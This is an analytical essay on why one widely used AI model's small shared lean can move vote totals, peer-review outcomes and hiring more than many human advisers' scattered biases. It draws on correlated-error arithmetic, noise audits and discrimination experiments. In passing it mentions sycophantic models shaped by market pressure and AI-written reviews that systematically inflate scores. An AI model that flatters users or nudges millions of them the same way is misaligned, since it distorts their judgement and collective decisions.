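# One AI model's shared lean compared with the scattered biases of many human advisers

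## Why individual biases cancel and a shared one does not

Anyone who gives advice has leans, which are systematic departures in one direction from the answer a neutral adviser would give. A surgeon may favor surgery too much, and an uncle may talk up the party he has always voted for, without being dishonest or even aware of it. When many people consult many different advisers, much of this bias cancels out overall because some advisers push their clients one way and others push theirs the opposite way. If those people all consult one AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, it pushes them all in the same direction, so its lean doesn't cancel out.

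This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A million undecided voters face a referendum with two options, A and B. In the first version, each voter asks a different, heavily biased person for advice. These advisers typically shift a voter's chance of choosing A by 20 percentage points, some upwards and some downwards, with no overall tendency. In the second version, all the voters ask the same nearly neutral model, which raises each voter's chance of choosing A by half a percentage point.

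The model gives any single voter much fairer advice than a human adviser does, but it moves the result more. Its half-point lean, across a million voters, adds 5,000 votes for A. The human advisers' leans are forty times as large, but they point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving a net shift of about 200 votes toward one side or the other. Chance alone shifts the vote of a million undecided people by about 500 either way, so nobody could detect the human advisers' leans in the result, while the model's effect would be ten times as large as that chance variation.

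### The arithmetic

An adviser's error, measured in points from the neutral answer, has two parts:

error of adviser i = b + eᵢ

Here b is the lean that all the advisers share, and eᵢ is the individual error of adviser i. The individual error includes both idiosyncratic bias (a lean peculiar to that adviser) and noise (unwanted variation between judgments of the same case). Across advisers, the individual errors average zero because b includes any common tendency by definition. Their standard deviation, σ, measures their typical size.

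Averaging the errors of n advisers leaves the shared lean b unchanged, because every error includes the same b. The individual errors partly cancel if they are unrelated to each other. Their variances then add, so the sum of n of them has a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the average, σ/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. In the total, the effect of the shared lean grows in proportion to n, while what remains of the individual errors grows only in proportion to √n.

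With individual leans of 20 points and a shared lean of 0.5 points, the two compare as follows.

| Number of advisers | Standard error of the individual part (points) | Shared lean (points) | Shared lean ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 |

The shared lean and the combined individual biases typically have equal effects at (σ/b)² advisers, here (20/0.5)² = 1,600. Because the ratio is squared, a lean one-tenth as large, 0.05 points, reaches that point at 160,000 advisers, a hundred times as many. No user could notice a lean that small, but a popular chatbot has far more than 160,000 users.

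Real advisers fall somewhere between unrelated errors and identical ones. Doctors went to the same few medical schools, and neighbours read the same newspaper. Let s² be the variance of one adviser's whole error, and let r be the error correlation, meaning how far any two advisers' errors move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The sum of n errors then contains n variances of s² each and n(n−1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

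s²[r + (1−r)/n]

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The first term, rs², stays where it is however many advisers one adds. A second formula turns the same fact into a head count. The effective number of advisers is the number of independent advisers whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated group:

n/(1 + (n−1)r)

If the correlation r between advisers' errors is 0, n advisers are worth n independent ones, and if r is 1, they are worth only one. For values in between, they are worth fewer than 1/r independent advisers, however large n is. At a correlation of 0.1, ten advisers are worth about five independent ones, a hundred are worth about nine, and a million are worth just under ten.

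The referendum example fits this formula too, with one extra assumption. Suppose that nobody knows in advance which way the shared lean will fall, so that it too is a random draw, with a standard deviation of half a point. If a million human advisers all carried it on top of their own 20-point leans, the correlation between any two of them would be 0.5²/(0.5² + 20²), or about 0.0006. No one who compared two advisers, or two hundred, would ever detect a correlation that low. It still caps the effective number at about 1,600. For copies of a single model r is close to 1, and a million consultations are worth little more than one. (A model's answers do vary somewhat from one conversation to the next, and that variation averages out as human noise does.)

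The effective number measures how much a crowd gains from its size, not how good its advisers are. A single model with a half-point error is as accurate as the average of 1,600 independent human advisers with 20-point errors. With fewer advisers than that, the model is the better guide, even for the group as a whole. The crowd is more accurate only when it exceeds that size and its errors are unrelated.

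### When the cancelling works

The humans' advantage in the example depends on the outcome combining many people's decisions or views, as vote totals, market prices and a country's average opinion do. In a referendum, if one voter is wrongly steered to A and another to B, the two errors cancel. Much advice instead informs separate decisions, where errors do not cancel. If one judge gives a prison sentence two years too long and another gives somebody else a sentence two years too short, both sentences are still wrong. Even with votes, a shift in the total changes the winner only in a close contest. Moving 5,000 votes from B to A, as the model does, changes the margin by 10,000, so A still loses if it was going to lose by 100,000.

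For individual leans to cancel, they also have to centre near the neutral answer. Human advisers share a language, a class, a profession and a set of newspapers, which can tilt them in the same direction. Suppose that on top of their 20-point individual leans, the million advisers tilt towards B by 2 points on average. Averaging does not remove this shared tilt, just as it does not remove the model's. The tilt moves 20,000 votes, four times as many as the model moves, so switching the voters to the model would make the result fairer. The model's shared lean should therefore be compared with the one that human advisers already have, which is seldom zero.

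A shared lean also has less effect when fewer people consult the model. If only one voter in ten asks it and the rest ask people with no common tilt, the half-point lean moves 500 votes instead of 5,000, about as much as chance does. The effect also shrinks if listeners discount what they hear.

### From juries to correlated votes

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the idea that a crowd's errors offset each other its first mathematical form in 1785, in his *Essai* on majority decisions. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between a right and a wrong option. If each juror is more likely than not to be right and decides independently, a larger jury is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right about 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about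 98%.

The theorem also applies when jurors are slightly worse than chance. If each of a million jurors is right 49.5% of the time, the majority will almost always be wrong. A larger group magnifies whatever small tendency its members share, whether toward the right answer or the wrong one.

In 1907, Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors had paid to estimate what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess came within 1% of the true weight, although individual guesses missed by much more in both directions. If every visitor had first looked at the same faulty scale, the middle guess would have been off by roughly the scale's error, and adding more visitors would not have reduced it.

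The political scientist Nicholas Miller later found the effect in multiple-choice tests. Across a large number of tests, the group's answers scored substantially higher than the average individual's every time. He found similar effects in American election surveys when he treated questions about where candidates stood on the issues as test questions.

The premise that voters judge independently was always doubtful, since voters talk to each other and draw on the same sources. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) examines the case in which votes are correlated. The title's mention of free speech makes sense because people who hear different arguments tend to make different mistakes, which can cancel out.

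Kaniovski (2008) studied how correlation between votes affects juries whose members are all alike. His first theorem shows that positive correlation lowers a jury's chance of being right and negative correlation raises it. Enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which adding members helps. His second theorem describes a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference. So although the simple formulas above hold for averages, correlation alone does not determine how well a group will do on yes-or-no verdicts.

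Goodin and Spiekermann, reviewing the theorem's assumptions, argue that a systematic tendency to be wrong is unstable, which suggests that a shared lean should not last. They therefore reject the worry that voters are often incompetent, and they regard dependence between votes as the most serious concern. The instability argument is reasonable for large errors, which people presumably notice and correct. It is less reassuring for a lean of half a point, because no single answer would give anyone a reason to suspect it.

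### The claim as made for AI

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson made the argument about AI models directly in *The importance of AI character* (March 2026). They define character as the stable behavioural dispositions, such as obedience, honesty and cooperativeness, that shape how an AI system handles ethically significant situations. They expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions. They think character could then matter in rare situations with very high stakes, such as an attempted coup, and in common ones with low stakes, such as when a user asks how to vote or whether the AI is conscious. They write that the effect of any one low-stakes interaction may be modest while the total across hundreds of millions of them is enormous.

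That step needs a premise that the essay leaves unstated. Hundreds of millions of modest effects add up to something enormous only if they point the same way. Human advisers also have hundreds of millions of modest effects on each other, but most of the idiosyncratic ones cancel out. The AI case differs because the effects are correlated. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies, at least if the transition to very capable AI is fast, to someone choosing the whole future workforce of humanity from a wider range of personalities than people have ever displayed. Unlike an ordinary workforce, with its many different people, this one could consist of very many copies of a few hires.

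Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included a similar idea in its instructions for them. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution", a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the text is a crucial part of training and directly shapes how Claude behaves, although the model's outputs might not always live up to it.

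Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably explain what not to combine. Because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions are "more like *policies* than individual choices". The right response is the one that does best across everyone who might plausibly be asking. Claude should therefore refuse some requests even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer.

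This exercise is about misuse, where people with many different intentions get the same answer. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to leans, where one answer sways many different people. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid homogenizing people's views. By default, it asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and to keep a professional reticence about its own opinions on contested ones such as abortion. Anthropic also wants Claude to be cautious before acting on its own initiative, partly because errors made at scale can compound or repeat across conversations in ways that are harder to correct.

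These instructions target b in the formula rather than r. A company that serves one model to everyone can do little about the correlation between the copies, so it tries to bring their shared lean close to zero. Reticence addresses stated opinions, but a half-point lean could survive in something much less visible, such as which consideration an answer puts first. Only measurement could show whether a model instructed to be balanced is balanced to within half a point.

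Correlation can matter even where outcomes do not add up, and the constitution contains an example. Anthropic observes that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate (soldiers, officials, ordinary citizens), and that refusals among them act as a check. It wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of those "many hands". In a hypothetical plot that needs 100 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 38,000. If the officers are replaced with 100 copies of one model that has a 10% chance of being the kind that refuses, the chance that nobody refuses is 90%, even though the average willingness to refuse is the same. MacAskill and Davidson cite a real case from 1991, when Soviet commanders refused orders to storm the Russian White House and the coup then collapsed.

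### How much freedom a model's character has

MacAskill and Davidson also take seriously the main argument against their view, which is that outside forces will constrain an AI's character so tightly that the remaining differences hardly matter.

Competition is one such force, because companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want military and economic power. These pressures may push every leading company to build models with much the same character, which would be as helpful as possible, unwilling to refuse in some settings and perhaps sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Or they may push companies to build models that each customer can adjust to taste.

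The other force is human instruction. A model's character has little effect on tasks with a correct answer that someone can check. A user set on something unethical will usually ignore the model's objections, or get around them by splitting the task into innocent-looking parts, rewriting the model's standing instructions or retraining it. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how to divide its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. An AI adviser might nudge that choice, but people would make it, and market forces and the leadership's priorities would influence it far more.

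Customisation reduces the shared lean by turning one common character into many individual ones whose leans can offset each other. Pressure towards a single commercially successful character has the opposite effect. It may rule out some leans, but whatever lean it leaves or creates will be common to every company, so users who switch providers will not escape it.

MacAskill and Davidson first reply that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably. If AI development becomes very fast, the market may have no time to eliminate choices that make only a small difference to profits. Users often do not know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI whom to vote for may have only weak views on the candidates and on how to think the question through, and would be content with many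 kinds of answer. MacAskill and Davidson add that there will probably be only a handful of leading companies, which may copy from each other whatever seems to work. Copying would make their models' leans more correlated, and by the effective-number formula, five companies whose models' leans correlate at 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Many smaller firms may sell products built on these models, but the companies that make the models would still decide how much the characters could vary.

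The second reply is that some changes cost a company almost nothing. Constitutional crises are rare, so the market does little to shape how an AI behaves in one. Users who are mildly annoyed when a model encourages them to reflect on their values will not change providers over it. This reply fits the small shared lean best, because customers do not notice a lean of half a point and so will not leave over it.

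The third reply is path dependence, meaning that early choices may influence which constraints apply later. People don't yet have firm expectations about how an AI should behave. They could come to expect a model to have ethical commitments and be shocked when it helps with something shady, or they could come to see it as just a tool. Companies would build for whichever expectation took hold. Each generation of models also helps develop the next, so a lean in one model could influence later ones.

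In the fourth reply, MacAskill and Davidson concede a good deal. They accept that powerful actors will make demands once AI is capable enough to threaten them (the US government, for example, will not want an AI that would ever try to overthrow it). They argue for settling these demands in advance with a broad coalition, because a haphazard process could lead to power grabs or conflict between countries. This is a reason to start work early, but it does little to show that the constraints are loose.

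On the whole, the counterargument is strongest where one person makes one decision, as with the company dividing its computing power. There is only one nudge, and a determined human can overrule it. The counterargument is weakest for the voter with no settled view, who is one of millions asking a similar question. But the essay doesn't estimate how strongly current models nudge users or how many users act on the nudge. Without those two figures, the arithmetic shows only that a small shared lean could have a large effect.

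## How much of human bias is individual: sentencing, insurance, peer review and hiring

The human advisers in the referendum example barely moved the result because nearly all of their bias was individual. To find out whether real people's biases are like that, researchers can give many people the same case and compare their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in *Noise* (2021). They count both lasting and passing differences between people as noise.

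### Judges and underwriters

In a 1981 study described in the book, 208 US federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and proposed a sentence for each. They unanimously favored prison in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Across all 16 cases, the average term was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years for the same offender.

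Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split this variation into two parts. Some judges are harsher than others overall, and the standard deviation of this general severity was 2.4 years. Judges also depart from their own usual severity in particular kinds of case, such as by sentencing elderly offenders more lightly or fraud more heavily, and this too had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Because the squares of the two add, the total standard deviation is 3.4 years. General severity is idiosyncratic bias in the sense used earlier. Most of the case-by-case part probably is too, although we cannot separate a judge's lasting dislikes from his mood that day using one round of answers.

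Hypothetical cases may exaggerate the spread. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) studied real federal sentences in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges' averages should have been similar. They estimated that the averages of two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987. This figure covers only differences in general severity, and it is less than half the equivalent figure that the hypothetical cases imply.

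The insurance audit used the staff of a single company, who had the same training and guidelines. Executives wrote descriptions of realistic cases. Underwriters then quoted a premium for each, and claims adjusters estimated what a claim would cost. The audit measured the gap between two people's figures for the same case, as a percentage of the average of the two. Executives expected a gap of about 10%, but the median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. With a 55% gap, if one underwriter quotes $9,500, another quotes about $16,700. Customers did not know how much depended on which employee handled their file.

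A noise audit is easy to run because it needs no agreed right answer, but without one it can't measure a bias that everyone shares. Kahneman and his co-authors compare it to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bullseye isn't. If a shared bias had added two years to the sentence each of the 208 judges proposed, the spread would have been the same. The audits therefore support half of the premise, that individual biases are large, but leave open whether the shared bias is small.

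### The overcharged customer and the undercharged one

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that noise does harm even when it averages out. When the insurer quotes too high a price, it loses the customer, and when it quotes too low a price, it loses money on the policy. Both mistakes are expensive, even if the average quote is exactly right. One of the insurer's senior executives estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

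They give the objection a mathematical form with a standard formula for average error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The formula squares both and adds them, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. By this measure, the human advisers in the referendum example did 1,600 times as much damage as the model (20² against 0.5²).

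Both calculations are correct, but the formula suits separate decisions and the vote count suits totals. Sentencing involves both, because each wrong sentence harms someone, while the size of the prison population depends only on the average sentence. Suppose 500 judges each sentence 20 people, with the spread found in the 1981 study. Their individual leans would typically raise or lower the total of 70,000 prison-years by about 1,100. A shared lean of six months towards severity would add 5,000.

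Underwriters' pricing errors also fail to cancel out in total premium income, but for a different reason. Overcharged customers leave, so the total includes the premiums that were set too low but not those set too high. Even if the errors average zero across all quotes, the premiums collected are too low on average.

American sentencing also shows what happens when an institution replaces scattered judgment with a common rule. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, largely because sentences varied between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the gap between two typical judges fell from 17% to 11% under the guidelines. But the guidelines also adopted a ratio that Congress had set in 1986, which treated one gram of crack cocaine the same as 100 grams of powder. Most defendants in crack cases were Black, and the ratio lengthened sentences in every federal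 district at once, whereas a harsh judge had affected only the cases in his own courtroom. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review suits noise audits because machine learning conferences handle thousands of papers on one timetable. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many papers. They did not tell the reviewers that a second committee was judging the same paper.

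| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee would have accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers, then, got in because of which reviewers they happened to be assigned. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, recall in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the inconsistency surprised some people, and that commentators soon pointed out that the committees had not done much better than chance. Some of the disagreement concerned papers that could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases that a committee had marked as borderline,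 disagreement in 2021 fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

The average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. With three or four reviewers on each committee, that implies a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.3 between two individual reviewers. Much of a reviewer's score is therefore peculiar to that reviewer. Three or four reviews are too few to average out these individual differences, as the turnover among accepted papers shows. The differences do average out across thousands of papers, so one reviewer's taste has almost no influence on which kinds of research the field rewards. A taste shared by most reviewers would influence this, but the experiment could not have detected it because both committees would have had it.

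### When AI writes the review

A large natural experiment in replacing scattered reviewers with a few models took place at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the detector he used, so it has an interest in the result. As a check, he ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. ICLR has not published its own figure for the share of AI-generated reviews. Its rules allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it. The organisers ran two detectors and told the area chairs (the senior researchers who weigh the reviews) which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated.

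Emi found that the more AI was involved in a review, the higher its score tended to be. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of about 9,000 ICLR papers that each had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review, again by Pangram's labels. The AI reviews gave higher scores on average. Both sets of reviews covered the same papers, so differences in the papers' quality cannot explain the gap.

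Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that reviews people had written with some help from AI leaned about 0.25 points in the same direction at the two previous ICLR conferences. The AI-aided reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the human ones for weak papers, those that another human reviewer had given 3 or less, but the gap disappeared for good papers. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, review papers with no human involved. It gave almost all of them between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. At ICLR 2025 it scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, so reviewers who used AI evidently did not just copy its score.

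Such a lean affects which papers are accepted only if it favours some over others. A conference has a limited number of places, so if every score rose by 0.25 points, the chairs could raise the acceptance threshold by 0.25 and accept the same papers. At ICLR the lean did not cancel out, because only some papers had an AI-assisted reviewer. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compares pairs of ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics and scores, only one of which had an AI-assisted review. That review raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 points for borderline papers. Matching can miss other differences between the papers, and the AI models of that period are now old.

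*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a third conference, ICML 2026, that found almost no difference in acceptance rates or scores. The trial assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that let them use it to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, and mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32. This is the best-designed study of the group, but it tests a policy rather than AI-written reviews. Some reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it forbade. By Pangram's estimate, 52.2% of reviews were human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser policy. Because the groups differed by only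 15 points, the trial would show less than a sixth of any effect that AI involvement has on a review's score.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

The simplest shared lean is in the average score, and an organiser who knows about it can subtract it. Shared opinions about particular papers are harder to correct. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49, while human reviewers' scores for the same papers correlated at 0.14. AI and human scores correlated at 0.15.

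High agreement could simply mean that the AI reviewers are better at recognising quality. The three correlations allow a rough test. If human reviewers agree with each other, and with the AI, only because they all pick up something real about the paper, that common element can account for a correlation between AI reviewers of about 0.15² ÷ 0.14, or 0.16. The other 0.33 comes from something the AI reviewers share with each other but not with the humans. It could be merit that people overlook, or it could be shared error. If all of it is error, four AI reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones. With only 60 papers, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.1, so the split is a rough guide at best.

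The AI reviews were also more alike in their text than the human ones. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Two human reviews of the same paper scored 0.811 on average, and two AI reviews scored 0.882. The AI reviews also repeated phrases from paper to paper. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference in similarity was much smaller in the reviews that ICLR received, where pairs of reviews of different papers scored 0.486 if both were fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, and some presumably edit the output.

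*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same correlation, 0.48, among three AI reviewers at a conference for papers with AI authors. GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer, with an average score of 2.30 on a six-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.0. In the ICLR simulation, GPT-5.1 was more lenient than Claude, averaging 7.3 to Claude's 6.1 on a ten-point scale where humans averaged 4.3. A model's strictness seems to depend heavily on its version, its instructions and the papers it reviews, but in both settings the models tended to agree on which papers were better.

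There is evidence on the other side. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5's scores for ICLR papers were too high but correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. Part of the gap between 0.62 and 0.15 arises because an average of several people's scores contains less noise than one person's score. In the same comparison, two other models, Llama and Qwen, hardly separated accepted papers from rejected ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three current models on 300 ICLR papers and found that they used a narrower range of scores than people do. Model and human reviews listed many of the same weaknesses, but the models' reviews more often criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods, and people's reviews the amount of computation required. If models wrote most reviews, researchers everywhere would have more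 reason to add comparisons and less reason to reduce computation.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel because the reviewers have different expertise, whereas models trained on similar data make correlated errors. As evidence of the effect, they report that average human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than average AI scores did, by 0.822 to 0.710 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That comparison favours the humans, since area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged and may have discounted them. Acceptance is also a poor test of a paper's quality, because a second committee would reject half of the accepted papers. The 0.49 figure is therefore better evidence for correlated errors than the prediction of decisions is. The argument also applies more to the direction of a field than to the decision on a single paper, because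 three or four reviews are too few for human errors to cancel reliably.

### The bias that recruiters share

None of these audits could show whether the people in them leaned the same way, because nobody knew the right sentence, premium or score. Experiments on discrimination avoid this problem. If two job applications differ only in the applicant's name, the neutral answer is to treat them alike, so any average difference in treatment is a shared lean.

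For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications, with randomly assigned names and other characteristics, for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest companies in the United States. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation below the average had almost no gap, and a company one standard deviation above it had a gap of 4 points.

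In the same experiment, employers' biases mostly offset each other for gender, but not for race. The average gap between men and women was too small to distinguish from zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, larger than for race, with some companies favouring men and others favouring women. A woman who applies to a hundred of these employers will meet plenty of bias, but most of it will cancel out in the total number of replies she gets. A Black applicant who does the same can expect about two fewer replies than an equally qualified white applicant, and applying to more employers will not reduce the gap.

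Industry explained roughly half of the variation between companies in both gaps, so employers in the same industry tend to have similar biases. Companies' gaps also persisted over time and across locations, which suggests that they come more from company habits than from the whims of particular recruiters. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

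Kline, Rose and Walters found smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruiting. This is a correlation, and centralised companies may differ in other ways, but it is evidence against a general preference for scattered judgment. When many people share a prejudice, a single procedure with less prejudice does less harm, both to individual applicants and in total. In hiring, the human lean to compare with a model's is 2.1 points for race and close to zero for gender.

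### What noise does to biased advice

People seldom just obey the advice they receive, whether it comes from a colleague or a machine. Poodiack Parsons, Torenvlied and Bodini (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated what happens when advice with a lean reaches people who already have a view. Their model has four decision-makers, whom one can picture as police officers on patrol, wandering at random among 1,000 residents. On meeting a resident, an officer has a prior belief z between 0 and 1 that the person is guilty, receives advice, and arrives at a new belief:

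new belief = z^β + ε

The officer detains the resident if the new belief is at least 0.5. The exponent β is the lean of the advice. The advice is neutral when β is 1, pushes towards detention when β is below 1, and pushes away from it when β is above 1. The term ε is a random shock between −c and c. Algorithmic advice has no shock (c = 0), while for human advice c is 0.25 or 0.5.

In the simulations, noise weakened the effect of biased advice, most clearly when the bias was strong. The rule explains why. If prior beliefs and shocks are both spread evenly over their ranges, the share of residents whom officers detain is as follows.

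| Lean of the advice | No noise (c = 0) | Strong noise (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards detention (β = 0.5) | 75% | 67% |
| Neutral (β = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Against detention (β = 2) | 29% | 33% |

Advice that leans towards detention moves many doubtful officers just over the threshold for detaining someone. Random shocks move some of them back below it and a few others above it, but fewer officers were just below the threshold, so the shocks weaken the lean's overall effect. This depends on the decision being all or nothing. If officers instead chose how long to hold someone in direct proportion to their belief, the shocks would average out and the lean would keep nearly its full effect.

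Noisier advice did not make the totals vary more between runs, because the noise cancelled out over many encounters. The differences between runs came from chance variation in who met whom. When Poodiack Parsons and colleagues gave the officers strong prior beliefs in one direction, only advice that strongly opposed those beliefs changed what they did. A polarised force, half of it suspicious and half hesitant, responded to advice to detain but hardly at all to advice against it.

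Noise therefore reduces bias only in a narrow sense. In the model, an officer's prior belief is unrelated to whether the resident is guilty, so noise cannot help officers tell guilty residents from innocent ones. When the advice leans towards detention, noise reduces both wrongful and justified detentions. Poodiack Parsons and colleagues recommend considering algorithms where human decisions vary widely, and warn against them where the algorithm's bias is strong. They also acknowledge that present-day AI systems have some noise, although the model assumes they have none.

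All the human advisers in any one simulation also share the same lean, and differ from the algorithm only in applying it less consistently. The simulations therefore leave out the kind of cancelling found in the gender results. If half of the advisers leaned towards detention (β = 0.5) and half against it (β = 2), with no noise, officers would detain about 52% of residents, close to the neutral 50%. By comparison, strong noise around a shared lean only lowers the share detained from 75% to 67%.

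## Two employers, one ranking algorithm: the 2021 model and its critics

In that simulation, one officer's decision didn't affect the other officers' options, but when an employer hires someone, its competitors must choose from the people who remain. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this competition can make a shared algorithm harm the firms that use it, even if it has no lean. Two firms that both switch to the same, more accurate ranking of candidates can end up with worse hires, on average, than if both had kept their less accurate recruiters.

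Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. In this model, the harm occurs in normal conditions, without the rare shocks that the analogy suggests.

### How the model works

In the model, every candidate has a true value, which is the same for all firms but hidden from them. A firm sees only a ranking, which is the true order with some random mistakes. It can get this ranking from its own human recruiter or from a vendor's algorithm. Recruiters make their mistakes independently. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but they are the same for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate on their list who is still available. Nobody turns down an offer.

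Suppose two firms are choosing among Ann, who is worth 3, Ben, who is worth 2, and Cara, who is worth 1. In the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings, a ranking's probability is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. A smaller q means fewer mistakes. Let q be 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, recruiter | Probability, algorithm |
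|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A recruiter therefore ranks Ann first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is the average over all the rankings and both orders of hiring.

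| The firm uses | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The shared algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gets a better hire from the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. The average quality of each firm's hire is then 2.236, lower than the 2.241 it would be if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

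### Why the total falls

Sharing the algorithm raises the average value of a hire from 2.429 to 2.472 for the firm that hires first and lowers it from 2.054 to 2.000 for the firm that hires second.

A little over half of that fall occurs because the second firm lacks an independent ranking. Suppose the first firm takes Ben by mistake. A second firm with its own recruiter then picks Ann over Cara 76% of the time, but one using the same list as the first does so only 68% of the time, because a list that puts Ben above Ann is more likely than usual to put her below Cara as well. The rest of the fall comes from tougher competition, since a first firm with a better ranking takes Ann more often and leaves weaker candidates for the second.

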